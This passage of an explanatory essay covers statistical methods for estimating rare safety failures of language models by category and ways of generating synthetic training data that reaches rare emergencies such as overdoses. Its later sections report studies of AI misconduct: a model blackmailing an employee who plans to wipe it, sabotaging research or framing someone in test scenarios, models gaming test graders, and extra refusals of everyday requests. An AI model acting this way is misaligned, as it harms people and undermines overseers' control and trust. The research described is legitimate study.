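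Suppose a developer decides that no category should have a serious failure rate above 0.3%. Under the beta-binomial model, the category with two failures in 400 answers has an estimated rate of 0.21%, but there is a 21% chance that its true rate is above the limit. A category with 43 failures in 20,000 answers would have the same estimate but less than a 1% chance of being above the limit, so only the first category needs more grading.

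The chance at which the developer should act depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous category compared with raising a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the developer should investigate whenever the chance exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (Ginestet, 2011) develops a rule of this kind, in which missed cases and false alarms can be weighted differently, and applies it to hospital infections in the UK.

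These probabilities are reliable only if the model behind them is. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, studied school tests, including an American one whose results are withheld for groups of fewer than 62 pupils. A standard small-area model gave narrow intervals that were badly miscalibrated. Their version, which estimates from the data how much each regression coefficient may differ between areas, had close to the intended coverage. A developer who used the standard model to calculate the chance of exceeding a limit might be confident in a wrong answer.

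### Keeping the spread between categories

Shrunken estimates vary less than the true rates. In the example with γ at 0.29, the standard deviation across the ordinary categories is 0.1 percentage points for the true rates but only 0.05 for the estimates. A chart of the estimates would make the model's safety look more uniform than it is.

Constrained Bayes estimators, which Ginestet reviews, move the estimates apart again until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true rates. When all categories have the same sample size, this means multiplying each estimate's distance from the average by 1/√γ, which is 1.87 here. The estimate for two failures in 400 answers rises from 0.21% to 0.31%, and for four failures from 0.36% to 0.58%. The typical error for ordinary categories rises from 0.08 to 0.10 percentage points, still well below the 0.16 for the direct rates. "Triple-goal" estimators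 are designed to combine a realistic spread, good rankings and reasonable estimates for each category.

Ginestet found that triple-goal estimators described the spread best, but ordinary shrunken estimates were already close to optimal for sorting units into those above and below a limit when both kinds of error counted equally. A developer would therefore use the triple-goal estimates to show how unequal the categories are, and the probabilities to decide which ones to investigate.

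Agencies also adjust small-area estimates so that they add up to the total for a larger area. The Census Bureau does this by multiplying the county estimates in each state by a common ratio. *Direct-Assisted Bayesian Unit-level Modeling for Small Area Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence* (2024) builds agreement with the larger area into the model itself, because models of rare events may otherwise smooth the estimates too much. Adjusting estimates for task categories in the same way would stop a developer from understating the total number of failures. But a common ratio would spread the missing failures over every category under the same heading, instead of assigning them to the dangerous category where they belong.

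### Uses in evaluating language models

Evaluators of language models have begun to use these methods, mostly to measure ability. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of four small models by topic. Across multiple-choice tests, shrinkage cut the average squared error by 30% compared with direct rates and by 20% compared with regression alone. The advantage disappeared on a set of text-generation tasks where most topics had many questions.

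Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, which are common when one task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Its hierarchical models group questions into subjects and subjects into broader domains, and estimates at each level draw on data from the others. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times as stable as those from the nearest alternative. AI evaluations still rarely use such models.

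In February 2026 the American standards institute published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which applies a related kind of statistical model to 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The method separates differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. That distinction would matter for emergencies too, since a language model that always fails on a particular tenth of overdose reports needs a different fix from one that fails a tenth of the time on every report.

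Two studies address safety more directly. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups similar prompts in a hierarchical model to study how well models withstand adversarial prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) measures how reliably GPT-4o mini refuses 100 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on tampering with voting machines, against a threshold of 95%. Both use prompts written or selected as attacks, and neither estimates the rate of serious failures in each category of ordinary use.

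The second experiment by Kawano and colleagues is the closest match to a request log, although it measures satisfaction rather than safety. They divided 68,371 answers, which 1,500 people had rated from 1 to 100, into 63 groups by language model and type of conversation. With a tenth of the ratings, the best combination of predictors and shrinkage reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, it also cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7. Precision improved most in these groups, which also had the lowest satisfaction.

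Kawano and colleagues suggest that shrinkage may be even more valuable for monitoring rare outcomes, but they did not test this. Average satisfaction, estimated from about 108 ratings per group, is much easier to estimate than a failure rate of 0.1%, because 108 graded answers would usually contain no failures at that rate. A fair test for safety would need a large log in which reviewers had graded every answer, with a few dangerous categories among many safe ones. It should score methods on whether they find the dangerous categories, as well as on average error.

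They also show that the sample must be random, or chosen with known probabilities. When they made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled, and didn't correct for it, adding more ratings didn't remove the bias. Failure rates from complaints or flagged conversations would be biased in the same way, and shrinkage would pass that bias on to the categories whose estimates draw on them.

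### Categories that nobody listed

A model fitted to many categories can predict the failure rate of a listed category with no graded answers, provided the category's features are known. The Census Bureau predicts poverty for counties whose survey data it could not use in the regression. Kawano and colleagues say it is an open question when such predictions are reliable for AI systems.

The Bureau also has a complete list of counties, and everyone in the country lives in one of them. No developer has a comparably complete list of tasks. If a task taxonomy lacks an entry for a danger, the regression has no row for it and makes no prediction. The missing mass can limit how common unlisted kinds of request are, but it gives no information about how often the model fails on them.

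If the list has an entry for medicines but none for overdoses, small-area estimation covers overdoses only as part of medicines. It could give a very accurate failure rate for medicines even if the model failed every person who reported an overdose. In the invented log, one medicine conversation in 2,500 is an overdose report, so answering all of these reports badly would raise the category's failure rate by at most 0.04 percentage points. A random sample of 400 medicine conversations would contain no overdose report 85% of the time.

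## How categories are expanded into synthetic training examples

A model that writes training examples might produce examples of a danger missing from the list of categories, even though a regression can't estimate a failure rate for that danger. Whether it does depends largely on how the developer turns category labels into examples.

### Fanning out from a few headings

Models repeat themselves when they write thousands of examples from the same instructions, so Kutasov and colleagues had to tell Claude never to use names such as Chen, Johnson or Sarah. Their main remedy for repetition is a fan-out, which they illustrate with documents about Claude's constitution written like ordinary web pages.

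Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. For each subtype, Claude can write several documents in one session, so that it can see the earlier ones and make the next one different. A fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft. The last step scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and keeps only those that score well. The prompt at every stage describes the overall goal.

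Kutasov and colleagues say that the method also works for conversations. They generated requests for ethical advice in a similar way, going from principles to types of request to scenarios. They don't mention using a request log in either process. The variety comes from the constitution, what staff wrote about the conduct that worried them, and whatever Claude could think of. Rare requests are therefore not at a disadvantage, because nobody counts how often users make them.

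A developer could also start a fan-out from the 200 categories of the invented log. To produce 10,000 synthetic requests, a model would write 50 for each category. If it wrote the 50 for "medicines" directly from the label and mentioned overdoses as rarely as real users do, it would produce 0.02 overdose reports on average. If it first split medicines into 20 narrower kinds of request, including accidental overdose, and divided the 50 evenly among them, it would produce two or three overdose reports, more than 100 times as many.

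The method can fail at the split. If the model lists dosage, side effects, storage and 17 other everyday subjects, overdoses get no branch, and a second run of the same model may well leave out the same things. Adding a sentence to the description of the goal that asks for requests where a bad answer could injure somebody is an easy way to reduce this risk. Every stage receives the description, so the sentence should shift the whole tree towards dangerous requests.

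### Keyword pools and quotas

*NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords to generate practice tasks for AI agents that do terminal and office work. The developer writes a short statement of the skill the agent needs. A model then searches the web for evidence of what such work involves, and produces a profile of how often each type of task occurs and a large stock of scenarios. Some of the scenarios come from a pool of keywords, which a model draws up from web research or its own knowledge. The program picks keywords from the pool and has a model either invent a scenario around them or search the web for a real one. It discards scenarios that are too similar to those it already has, then combines each remaining scenario with a type of task chosen according to the profile.

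The profile made the tasks much more varied. With it, 3,600 terminal tasks covered 24 types of task, and the ten most common combinations of features accounted for 21% of the collection. Without it, a strong model with many different scenarios still produced 2,000 tasks of only about three types, and the ten most common combinations accounted for 79%.

The profile's weights reflect demand, so if overdose reports got their true share of the invented log, the profile would produce almost none. The keyword pool doesn't have this problem if it contains both "overdose" and "dosage", because a program can draw the two words equally often.

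Sampling can also favour the rare directly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, create tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For each application, a model builds a tree of features from the manual and web research. The tree for one spreadsheet program has 147 endpoints, such as conditional formatting. Each task also belongs to a cell in a grid of three platforms, ten fields of work, three levels of difficulty, four settings, and one or several applications, which makes 720 cells. The sampler counts the tasks in every cell and favours the emptier ones:

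chance of choosing a cell ∝ 1 ÷ number of tasks already in it

If one cell has 50 tasks and another has 5, the next task is ten times as likely to go to the second. A later pass fills the remaining gaps, and another looks for edge cases, such as unusual orders of applications.

For alignment data, the grid could combine the 200 topics and four levels of urgency from the invented log. Spreading 10,000 examples evenly over those 800 cells would produce 12 or 13 examples of medical emergencies, no matter how few users had reported.

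Quotas need to be checked against the finished dataset, though. The appendix to *CUA-GYM* states a minimum of 1,000 tasks per application, which would require at least 110,000 tasks for its 110 applications, but the finished collection has only 32,112.

Wang and colleagues used American occupational categories and the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic compiles by running Clio on Claude conversations, to help choose their applications. Categories from a request log have therefore already shaped published training data. But the data is for training skills, as NexForge's is, and both papers measure success by average scores on benchmarks of ordinary work. They provide good evidence that variety is worth planning, since 3,000 training runs spread over 80 applications helped slightly more than 3,000 spread over 10. Neither paper provides evidence about rare but serious requests.

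### Prompts learned from a private log

A developer could train a model to imitate the logged requests directly, without a category list. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues did this in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) because companies were showing users' requests to the workers who write and rate answers. They found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text in about 12,000 requests from a public chatbot site, even though the site's operators had tried to remove conversations that identified people.

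In one study, researchers trained LLaMA 13B, a 2023 model, on 180,000 real requests so that it could write similar ones, adding noise during training to provide differential privacy. The trained model then wrote a million synthetic requests, which the researchers sorted into 1,000 clusters. They counted how many real requests were nearest to each cluster and added noise to the counts. To make the mix more realistic, they drew synthetic requests from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count. The total ε was about 6.

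The synthetic requests were nearly as useful as the real ones. Yu and colleagues trained small models on each set and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a model trained on public academic tasks. The model trained on real requests won 68.9% of comparisons, and the one trained on private synthetic requests won 67.8%.

At the rate in the invented log, 180,000 requests would include about four overdose reports. This method handles such reports better than a keyword summary in one respect, because it produces whole requests and has no minimum count. If the trained model wrote overdose reports at the true rate, a million synthetic requests would contain 20 of them, spread among ordinary medicine questions, and about four would remain after the final selection.

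However, the noise in training is there to limit the influence of a few records, so the model can't be relied on to learn that rate from four examples and would have to draw mostly on its earlier training. The voting step doesn't help either, because the noise added to each cluster's votes has a standard deviation of 10, which is small compared with the average of 180 votes but large compared with four. If overdoses had their own cluster, its total after noise would be positive about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a cluster with no votes. Since the method treats negative totals as zero, even a cluster with no votes would contribute about four requests on average. Yu and colleagues found no coherent meaning in the clusters with the fewest votes.

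The study didn't test rare requests, and its comparison used 800 random ones. About one in 60 random samples of that size would contain an overdose report.

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) describe two lines of work on private synthetic text. One, which includes Yu and colleagues' method, trains a model on private data with noise and has it write the text. The other has an unchanged model write candidates, then selects those closest to the private data using a method that also protects privacy, so it can only select from texts the model wrote.

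Alignment often uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and Gao and Yang generate such pairs privately. They group the private comparisons by kind of preference, discard groups with too few examples, and learn a scoring rule for each of the rest. A model then writes several answers to a public prompt, and the best and worst according to one of the scoring rules form a new pair. On one test of helpfulness and harmlessness, a small model trained on these pairs won 56% of comparisons, against 37% for one trained on the real pairs.

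Gao and Yang take their prompts from a public collection so that none of the privacy budget goes to writing new ones. The private data therefore affects which answer is chosen but not what the questions are about. An overdose report gets into the training data only if the public collection already contains one.

### Aiming at features inside the model

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, provides the most striking evidence that a generator can produce examples of rare cases when given a list of them. The team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Chinese text or toxic language, and only 50 or 100 are active at any point in a text.

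For the model Qwen3-8B, they worked with about 65,000 features. Another model read a short description of each feature and scored its relevance to safety training, and those above a cut-off became the targets. The team then checked which targets an existing set of safety examples never activated. For each missing feature, a model wrote a plain request from the description, along with versions disguised in the way that attackers disguise theirs. It also wrote an answer, which refused harmful requests and helped with harmless ones. The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature. They measured

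coverage = target features that at least one example activates ÷ all target features

The targeted examples covered 99.74% of the features on the list. The same number of examples on random safety topics missed a substantial part of the list, and sampling from the existing collection added coverage slowly once only rare features remained.

The method almost guarantees a high coverage figure because it keeps only requests that activate a target feature and then counts the targets they activate. A single example is enough for a feature to count as covered. The team drew the "natural" examples used for comparison from WildJailbreak, a safety training set mostly written by GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how slowly the same features would turn up in real users' requests.

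Training results are a more independent test. The team trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary data plus various sets of safety examples, then tested it with harmful and harmless requests:

| Safety examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
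| 4,000 existing, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on the targeted set of 8,000 examples gave close to the same accuracy as training on a set 15 times as large. But all of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more attacks succeeded than with either of the other sets of 8,000. Fewer needless refusals help people such as a parent whose question about tablets might look suspicious. However, this is different from blocking rare attacks, which one might expect from 99.74% coverage of safety features.

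### Expert categories with narrow keywords

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much a detailed taxonomy can help a generator find failures. The Google team generates questions for testing models, but the same steps could produce training data. They start from a definition of a sensitive subject. A model then drafts two levels of categories, which researchers review and refine. The reviewers agreed on at least 90% of these categories but disagreed considerably about the narrower keywords at a third level. To avoid having people write keywords for each new subject, the team trained a model on 2,576 examples from experts. This training raised the accuracy of its keywords from 60% to 88%.

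A model next searches for published documents about each keyword and notes which countries and groups of people they mention. The final questions combine the keyword with these details. Rashid and colleagues put the questions to four leading models, and the table gives the average share of answers that failed:

| Source of the questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing sets written by people | 23.6% | 7.9% |
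| A model without the taxonomy | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The four models looked much safer on questions that a model generated without the taxonomy than on the other sets. Two levels of the taxonomy gave most of the improvement, and the narrow keywords added another three to five percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a failure rate five times as high as with human questions, applies to one model on self-harm. On medical advice, another model failed 32.3% of NodeSyn's questions and 31.8% of the human ones.

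An automated grader decided which answers failed, and reviewers disagreed with about 9% of the results they checked. An answer giving medical advice failed if it included neither a warning nor a statement that the adviser was an AI. An answer that told a parent to wait and see could therefore pass with a disclaimer, while one that only said to call an ambulance could fail. Even so, questions about emergency medical procedures were among those with the most failures across all four models, which is a good reason to give emergencies their own branch.

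### Who wrote the list

A generator can produce good examples for every category on a list and still miss every danger the list omits, so the source of the list matters as much as the generation method.

| Work | Where the list comes from | What keeps a danger off it |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution, staff concerns and Claude's ideas | Neither staff nor Claude thinks of it |
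| Zhao and colleagues | A statement of the skill, web research and a model's knowledge | Little public evidence that people need help with it |
| Wang and colleagues | Software manuals, occupational categories and usage data | It doesn't arise in the chosen applications |
| Yu and colleagues | Real requests, through noisy training | Too few people asked about it |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Features inside a model, rated by another model | No feature matches it, or the rating is too low |
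| Rashid and colleagues | Company policies, a model's draft and expert review | The policy doesn't cover it |

The Qwen team's list depends least on anyone's imagination, because the features come from the model's own training. A model may have a feature for a danger that no staff member would have named. But the rating step reintroduces judgement and could easily favour misuse over emergencies. A feature for "questions about how long a tablet takes to dissolve" might look irrelevant to safety, although such a question could come from someone whose child has just swallowed one. The danger may also lie in a combination of ordinary features, none of which would score highly alone.

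NodeSyn's definitions come from Google, OpenAI and YouTube content policies. Such policies cover what a model shouldn't provide in more detail than the emergencies in which it should act quickly. For poisonings, a poisons centre's call categories might be a better starting point. Like keyword taxonomies of user tasks, they come from a log of requests, but almost all of those requests are about suspected poisonings.

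### Generated requests and real ones

Even if the right danger is on the list, a model may write about it in a way that real people don't. Kutasov and colleagues say many of their generated user messages didn't sound human. The messages opened with "Hi there" or the user's name, gave too much background, and set everything out in tidy paragraphs. The team had Claude review the messages for these faults. Such faults matter for emergencies, where someone may type four words and leave out the drug, the dose and the age.

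Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, measured how such differences can change a practical conclusion. They studied a system that answers questions from the Danish national encyclopedia's roughly 240,000 articles and declines to answer if its search finds nothing relevant. A language model can improve the search by first rewriting the question or inventing a sample answer to search with, but this is slow, so the researchers wanted to know how often it was necessary.

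One study compared 1,000 real queries with three sets of 1,000 synthetic ones. Over 90% of the synthetic queries needed help from a language model, compared with 27.8% of the real ones. An ordinary search found sources for the rest of the real queries. Real users mostly typed a short phrase, such as "human anatomy", that matched the title or text of an article. The synthetic queries were longer and used a wider vocabulary that matched the articles less well.

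Hussain and Nielbo had a model shorten the synthetic queries into keyword phrases, but these still overstated the advantage of using a language model for search. The best method that used one beat ordinary search by 33 percentage points on the phrases, compared with 14 points on real queries. The phrases were short but still had a richer vocabulary than people use when they search.

The study tested search rather than safety, and used one encyclopedia in one language. Its synthetic queries made the task look harder than it was, while the generic synthetic questions in Rashid and colleagues' test made models look safer than they were. We therefore can't assume that synthetic requests will overstate the risk rather than understate it. A model trained on careful, complete overdose reports might handle those perfectly and still mistake a four-word message for a riddle or a typing error.

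Private imitation of the log reproduces the style of real requests much better. Yu and colleagues scored how closely different sets of requests resembled real ones, from 0 to 1. Their private synthetic requests scored 0.975, and the public academic tasks scored 0.124. A model can learn style despite the noise that hides any individual request, because thousands of requests share it.

The two approaches could complement each other. A fan-out could supply the subject, such as a toddler and some heart tablets, and a model trained privately on the log could phrase it as a typical user would. But people in an emergency may not write like typical users, so a developer would still want to compare the output with real emergency messages. None of these papers tests the combination.

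### Training on generated text again and again

Rare cases can also disappear when each model learns from text that the previous one wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this repeated training leads to "model collapse," in which the rare parts of the original data disappear first.

Rare requests can disappear from synthetic training data by chance alone. For example, a training set of 100,000 examples might include two overdose reports. A model learns from this set and writes a new one of the same size, in which each kind of request is, on average, as common as before. The next model learns only from the new set. The number of overdose reports varies at random from round to round, and once it reaches zero, later models have none to copy. The chance that none are left is 14% after one round, 54% after five and 71% after ten. A subject that started with 200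 examples would almost certainly still be present after ten rounds.

Models also tend to make rare cases rarer by over-producing typical ones. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for extreme events such as market crashes and floods, finds that standard generative models concentrate on common cases and represent extremes poorly. If the model also wrote 10% fewer overdose reports in each round than it had learned from, the average number of reports would fall from two to 0.7 after ten rounds.

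Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues published the main reply, also in 2024. They argued that collapse happens when each round of synthetic data replaces the old data, which developers have little reason to do. When they instead added each round to the original data, the errors did not keep growing. In the example, the two real overdose reports would stay in the training set, but their share of it would keep shrinking if the synthetic additions contained none.

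Starting every round of the fan-out from a written list also helps guard against collapse. The model can produce overdose reports even if the last set contained none, as long as "overdose" is on the list and the model can still describe an overdose accurately. Collapse is a greater risk when a developer derives the next list from the last synthetic set, or lets a model choose its subjects freely.

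The methods that Gu and colleagues review for extreme events also deliberately sample from the rare end of the distribution. One of them scores how extreme each sample is, fits a curve to the highest scores, and generates new samples from that curve. It can produce realistic maps of exceptionally heavy rain from few real examples. Unlike rainfall, the stakes of a request have no natural scale, so a developer who wanted to do the same for requests would first need a reliable score for how much harm a bad answer could do.

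### What a generator can put back

A generator can restore a rare request if it can infer the subject from the labels and general knowledge. Many of the requests lost in earlier steps can be restored this way. For example, a model given the label "medicines" could still supply "overdose" even if a minimum count had removed it, noise had hidden it, or the keyword set had no word for it. SHIP's model proposes missing categories in a similar way.

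A developer could measure how well this works by picking 60 kinds of poisoning at random from a poisons centre's records, giving the generator only the ordinary category list, and counting how many of the 60 appear in the requests it writes. As in the seeding test, a perfect score would suggest that the generator covers at least 95% of the kinds in those records. The score would overstate how well it covers dangers in general, because a model's training data probably includes most poisonings that a centre has recorded.

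Generating more examples cannot recover information about the log that the labels left out, such as how often users report overdoses and what words they use. It also cannot show which unusual combinations of details, such as a painkiller and an old liver problem, occurred in the log.

The answers need as much care as the requests. A model that invents an overdose report may answer it with the same bad advice it would give a real user. If a tenth of its answers about overdoses are wrong, a tenth of the overdose examples will be wrong too, unless the errors are found and removed. Rewriting an answer to fit a constitution improves its values but doesn't add knowledge of toxicology. Wang and colleagues take a useful precaution by preventing the agent that writes the check for a task from seeing how the other agent solved it. For overdoses, a pharmacist or a model with a poisons manual could likewise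 decide what a good answer must contain before reading the draft.

New dangers are the hardest to cover with synthetic examples. If teenagers started daring each other to swallow some household product last week, the dare can't be in the training data of a model that finished training last year. A generator that searches the web, as NexForge does, might find it once somebody has written about it. Until then, the only evidence may be a handful of private conversations, and a developer can learn of the danger only by examining the conversation log.

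## Whether safe behaviour in rare cases needs examples of them

A model might respond well to a new dare even if its training data doesn't include it. People often cope with emergencies they have never faced, because they care about whoever is in trouble and know roughly how the world works. If models can do the same, it matters much less that category lists lose rare requests. The best evidence that they can comes from experiments on a different problem, which is how to stop an AI from doing something unethical to get its way.

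### Good conduct with and without good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads company emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Across the three scenarios, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

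Their first remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, cut misconduct only to 15%.

The researchers then changed how the AI in the examples explained itself. Claude wrote the new answers with extra instructions, for example to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the examples still resisted the tempting option, but it now discussed why that option was wrong instead of ignoring it. Training on these answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

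The most surprising dataset contained no temptation for the AI at all. A user asks for advice because they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---:|---:|
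| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The advice hardly helped without the final rewrite to fit the constitution. So a developer who adds overdoses to a category list but fills that category with mediocre answers may gain very little.

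Training on the advice dataset also led to better results on a broader automated test of misconduct than training on the imitation scenarios. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the imitation scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

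These results are good evidence that a model can behave well in a situation without having seen examples of it. But Claude wrote the dilemmas from a summary of the misconduct that worried the researchers, and people can only write such a summary about a danger they have already noticed.

A second set of experiments comes closer to that case. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, neither of which targeted blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement from material that never mentions the test, but a model that blackmails someone in about a fifth of runs is still not safe.

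Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in a situation far from its safety training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text. In the blackmail scenario, that might mean continuing the story as a science-fiction writer would. One of the scenarios supports this, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in it when the AI had a name other than Claude. The same fallback might work well for questions about overdoses, since the internet has plenty of sound advice about poisoning, though it also has forum posts that tell parents not to worry.

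### A gap that a list of topics would not show

The same experiments also give one of the clearest cases of harm from missing examples. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chat, with no use of tools such as email or file search. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether another part of training had rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that the gap in the safety data was largely responsible for the failures with tools.

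To test a remedy, researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to safety exercises in which a user makes a harmful request. The requests stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Misconduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios then fell somewhat faster during training than with the original exercises. The experiment changed the tools and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects.

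The original exercises already covered diverse topics, so a developer who checked them against a task taxonomy could have found every topic present and still missed the problem. The missing feature concerned what the model could do rather than what the user was asking about.

Other researchers have found the same gap between talking and acting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools under the same prompts and rules, and finds that some obey the rules in text but break them when they have tools. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on a constitution that forbids gaming a test. After training, the model cheated less on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note that a program would score by counting phrases like "grateful". But it cheated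 about as often as before on software tasks whose tests could be passed only by cheating.

Similarly, a model might give good advice when someone reports an overdose in a chat window, but behave differently when it handles the same report as an agent sorting a clinic's messages. A developer who has tested only the chat setting shouldn't assume that the agent is safe.

### Fifteen traits in twelve fields

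In June 2026 OpenAI published a broader test of whether good behaviour carries over. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues combined 15 traits with 12 fields. The traits included truthfulness, fairness, willingness to accept correction, and planning for what could go wrong, and the fields included health, law, engineering and games. A model wrote realistic conversations for the combinations, along with criteria for a good answer. The model being trained then earned rewards for meeting those criteria in the conversations.

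The conversations made up 5% of the training data in this phase. A comparison model had the same amount of training, with ordinary data in place of the conversations. The model with the trait training did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built for this purpose, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

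Two further experiments left whole fields out of training. A model trained on no health or science conversations still improved on health tests, some of which use criteria written by doctors. Another, trained only on health conversations, beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, with one significant loss. What it learned also carried over to programming, where its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

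The reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the full set of conversations, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests with the trait criteria, but on none when they rewarded general helpfulness. This fits the finding that advice on dilemmas helped Claude little without the final rewrite.

However, the trained model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. At ChatGPT's June 2025 message volume, that difference would mean about 31 million more refusals a day. Refusing may be right when someone is attempting misuse, but it can be dangerous when a frightened parent is asking for help. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, though, since the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered.

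Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real ChatGPT traffic. The model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. This is well below the average for the whole set, so the benefit for actual users may be smaller than the overall average.

### What an average can hide

A model can gain nine points on average and still get every question about overdoses wrong. If one question in a thousand is about an overdose, those errors lower its score by a tenth of a point.

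A model's good scores elsewhere are a weak basis for predicting how it will handle a missing case, such as one particular emergency. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of alignment and measured how well the other tests predicted the models' ranking on a test they had left out. The average correlation was only 0.29, though this is more than chance would produce and supports the idea that some models are better behaved in general.

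One of their examples resembles an overdose report. A user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, says they will be home alone, don't need a doctor and just want calming films. The comparison model recommends films. The model with the trait training warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist about tapering, and offers films only if they are already following a supervised plan.

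This is the kind of judgement one would want, but it may not show the model applying good values to unfamiliar situations. The researchers mention managing withdrawal from medication as one way their training data could illustrate planning for what could go wrong, so the model may well have been trained on something similar.

The comparison model probably knew that sudden withdrawal is dangerous, since this is in any reference work, but it didn't mention it. This suggests that training in general values such as caution can lead a model to use what it knows, though it can't supply a fact the model lacks. For example, somebody who takes too much paracetamol may feel well for the first day while the drug damages their liver. A kind, honest and careful model that didn't know this might tell them to wait and see how they felt.

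Some of the right responses to an emergency, such as taking a short and confused message seriously, follow from caring about people. Others are rules that have to be learned. For example, a person who has swallowed poison should not be made to vomit, though many people would guess the opposite. The case for doing without examples is much stronger for the first kind.

### Rules that a model has read about but never practised

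Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether a model follows a rule it has only read about. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter of seven clauses. They trained models on many documents about the whole charter, then on examples that called for only five of the clauses, and tested them on all seven.

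The models followed the five practised clauses every time. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had read unrelated documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of this gain came from worked examples in the documents, because it shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the examples of those two clauses with plain descriptions.

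In a second experiment, the models read about a fictional version of Python and then practised some of its rules. Their use of the other rules declined as they practised. This is worrying because training a model on common requests might similarly weaken its use of what it has read about rare ones.

A small number of contrary examples could also outweigh extensive training on text about a principle. In one set of 8,192 examples, the crew favoured by the charter was always the cheapest. A model trained on text about the charter and then on these examples chose the charter's crew in 90% of later cases where the charter and price favoured different crews. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured price over the charter reduced this to 13%, yet the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A few hundred overdose examples with wrongly reassuring answers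 might do similar damage, and asking the model about its principles wouldn't reveal it.

The charter is a harsh test because its clauses are arbitrary. Nobody could work out from general decency that a voyage should go to the crew with the fewest assignments this year. Blackmail is different, since a model has read many discussions of why it is wrong. Emergency advice is in between. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones used in the study.

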